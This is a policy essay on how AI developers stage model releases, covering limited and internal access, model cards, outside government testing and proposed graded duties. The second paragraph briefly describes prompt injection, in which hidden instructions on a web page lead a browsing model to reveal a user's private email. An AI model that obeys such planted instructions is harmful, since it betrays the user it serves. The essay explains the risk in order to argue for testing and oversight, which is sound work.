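OpenAI built Deep Research on a version of o3, which it didn't release separately until April, so the product gave subscribers the first public access to a new frontier model. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before launch. It published the system card on the day it extended access to cheaper plans, in effect tying publication to the wider rollout. But OpenAI hadn't vetted the $200 subscribers who got access first either, so there was no good reason to treat the first release as private.

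A product can create new risks even if the model inside it is unchanged. If a tool can read websites, an attacker can hide instructions on a page and try to make the model follow them. If the tool can also open a user's email, those instructions might get the model to reveal private messages. A test of the model alone may miss both problems. In Seoul, the companies promised to assess a "model or system" before deploying it, so the promise covers a new product built on an old model.

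Outside testers may need the finished product for this work. The US government's testing center, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can act on websites for a user. OpenAI says that early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and that CAISI's experts later attacked the released version to look for security flaws. Because early access and testing after release can serve different purposes, testing after release doesn't justify skipping early access. But a rule that allowed outside testing only before launch would miss flaws that appear in the final product.

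Google documented a new mode separately when it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on August 1, 2025. The card refers readers to the existing technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family for more detail. This is a good approach for other products because the developer has to describe only what has changed.

### Whether rules should encourage limited access

Limited access is both a stage of release and a safety measure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the Fairwind Program in its chapter on safety and security mitigations. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists staged access as a safety measure in a template based on the EU's Code of Practice.

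Early access is most useful in cybersecurity. If a model can find a flaw in hospital software, a hospital that gets the model before criminals do can fix the flaw first. Early access offers less protection against biological weapons, because defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software. A rule that treated a release to vetted users exactly like a public one could therefore leave cybersecurity defenders less time to fix flaws.

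Suppose a company has finished its own tests of a model but needs four more weeks to write a full report. If the law requires the report before anyone outside gets access, a hospital that could be using the model to fix its software has to wait four weeks, while the company's own staff can keep using the model. If the law requires only the tests and a short summary, the hospital can start at once. This is a good reason to delay the full report, but it doesn't justify delaying the tests.

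A stricter rule might also push companies to keep their best models internal. They could still use those models to write code or speed up research, and the public may not know the models exist. But companies need customers to pay for their models, and writing a report costs little compared with training a frontier model. The risk is probably small if the rule requires a short model card, and larger if it requires months of outside testing before the first customer gets access.

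The best protection against this is to cover internal use too, so that a company can't escape every duty by keeping a model private. Internal use can still be useful. In July, OpenAI's staff found failures that its formal tests had missed, and it was better to find them inside the company than after a public launch.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the stages

OpenAI moved toward separate rules for each stage in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. For internal deployment, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment.

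Other OpenAI policies apply even earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that followed this advice would have to justify continuing to train a model long before releasing it as a preview.

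OpenAI also began letting outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. In principle, this lets outsiders examine internal models, which they otherwise can't do. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

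Anthropic says it gave American and British government testers access to its systems at various stages of development, which allowed them to keep testing as the systems changed. Repeated testing suits a model that goes through several versions better than a single test shortly before launch. It also means the testers already know the system as its release approaches.

Google has separate rules for low-risk external releases and high-risk internal use, so its framework is close to OpenAI's. The main difference is that OpenAI describes a review each time a model moves to a new stage, while Google requires approval for internal use only when the model has reached certain levels and the use is high-risk.

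### Duties that grow with access

These practices suggest that a developer's duties could grow as more people get access to a model, or as the model gets access to more systems, instead of depending on a single deployment date.

Gradual release is older than Gemini. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so that it could look for misuse before releasing the largest. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described a range from fully closed to fully open systems, with steps such as gradual release and API access in between. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argued that companies' safety frameworks should also cover models they use only internally.

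The table shows how such duties could work for the cases above.

| Event | Developer's own testing | Outside testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model for important work | Test its behavior and security, then monitor its use | Confidential access if early tests show dangerous abilities | Results to a government; public notice of serious failures |
| Vetted outsiders get access | Finish the tests for dangerous capabilities | Start before access; finish first if the safety margin is small | Short public card |
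| The public can vote on an unnamed model | Finish the tests for dangerous capabilities | Optional for a short trial | Card when people can choose the model by name |
| Anyone can sign up, free or paid | Finish all tests, including those of safeguards | Finish before access | Full card on the same day; longer report by a fixed date |
| Users get a stronger version or new tools | Compare with the last fully tested version, and test what has changed | Repeat if the change creates a new danger | Updated card before the switch |

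Under these rules, Google would have had to finish testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, give outside testers time with it and publish a card by March 25, 2025. It could still have called the model experimental and published the technical report in June. For Carbon, a short card would have been due on October 28 and a full one on November 10.

Graded duties are harder to understand than a single date, and a small company may struggle to manage five sets of requirements. The rules would also need to cover companies that skip a stage. The simplest solution is to require a company that releases a model straight to the public to meet every testing duty at once.

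### Whether companies could relabel the stages

A company can call a large release "limited", just as it can call a public release "experimental". It might describe 50,000 customers as trusted testers, or treat contractors at another firm as internal staff. Google's definition of a low-risk release requires the release to be "small scale" but gives no number, so Google decides what counts as small.

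Measurable triggers make this harder. The most useful one is whether people can sign up without individual approval, because a journalist can check that in a few minutes by opening an account. A company could add a waiting list and approve everyone on it, but a regulator could ask how many applicants it had refused. If it had refused none, access is open, whatever the company calls it.

The number of users is harder for outsiders to see, but companies can count them. Google already requires Fairwind partners to authenticate each user and track employees' access, so it could give an auditor a reliable figure. The exact threshold would be arbitrary. But a company that stopped at 9,999 users to avoid a duty that starts at 10,000 would still have limited how many people could misuse the model, whereas changing a label from "public" to "experimental" would not.

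The number of users is a less useful test inside a company. Google's 2025 framework required safety reviews for large-scale internal rollouts of models that had reached certain critical levels, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The 2026 edition refers instead to high-risk uses, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. The change makes sense, because ten researchers who let a model run experiments unsupervised may create more danger than ten thousand employees who use it to write email. But a company could relabel a high-risk use more easily than a head count. A better trigger for review would be the permissions the company gives the model, such as the ability to change production code or start a training run, because computer systems record them and an auditor can check them.
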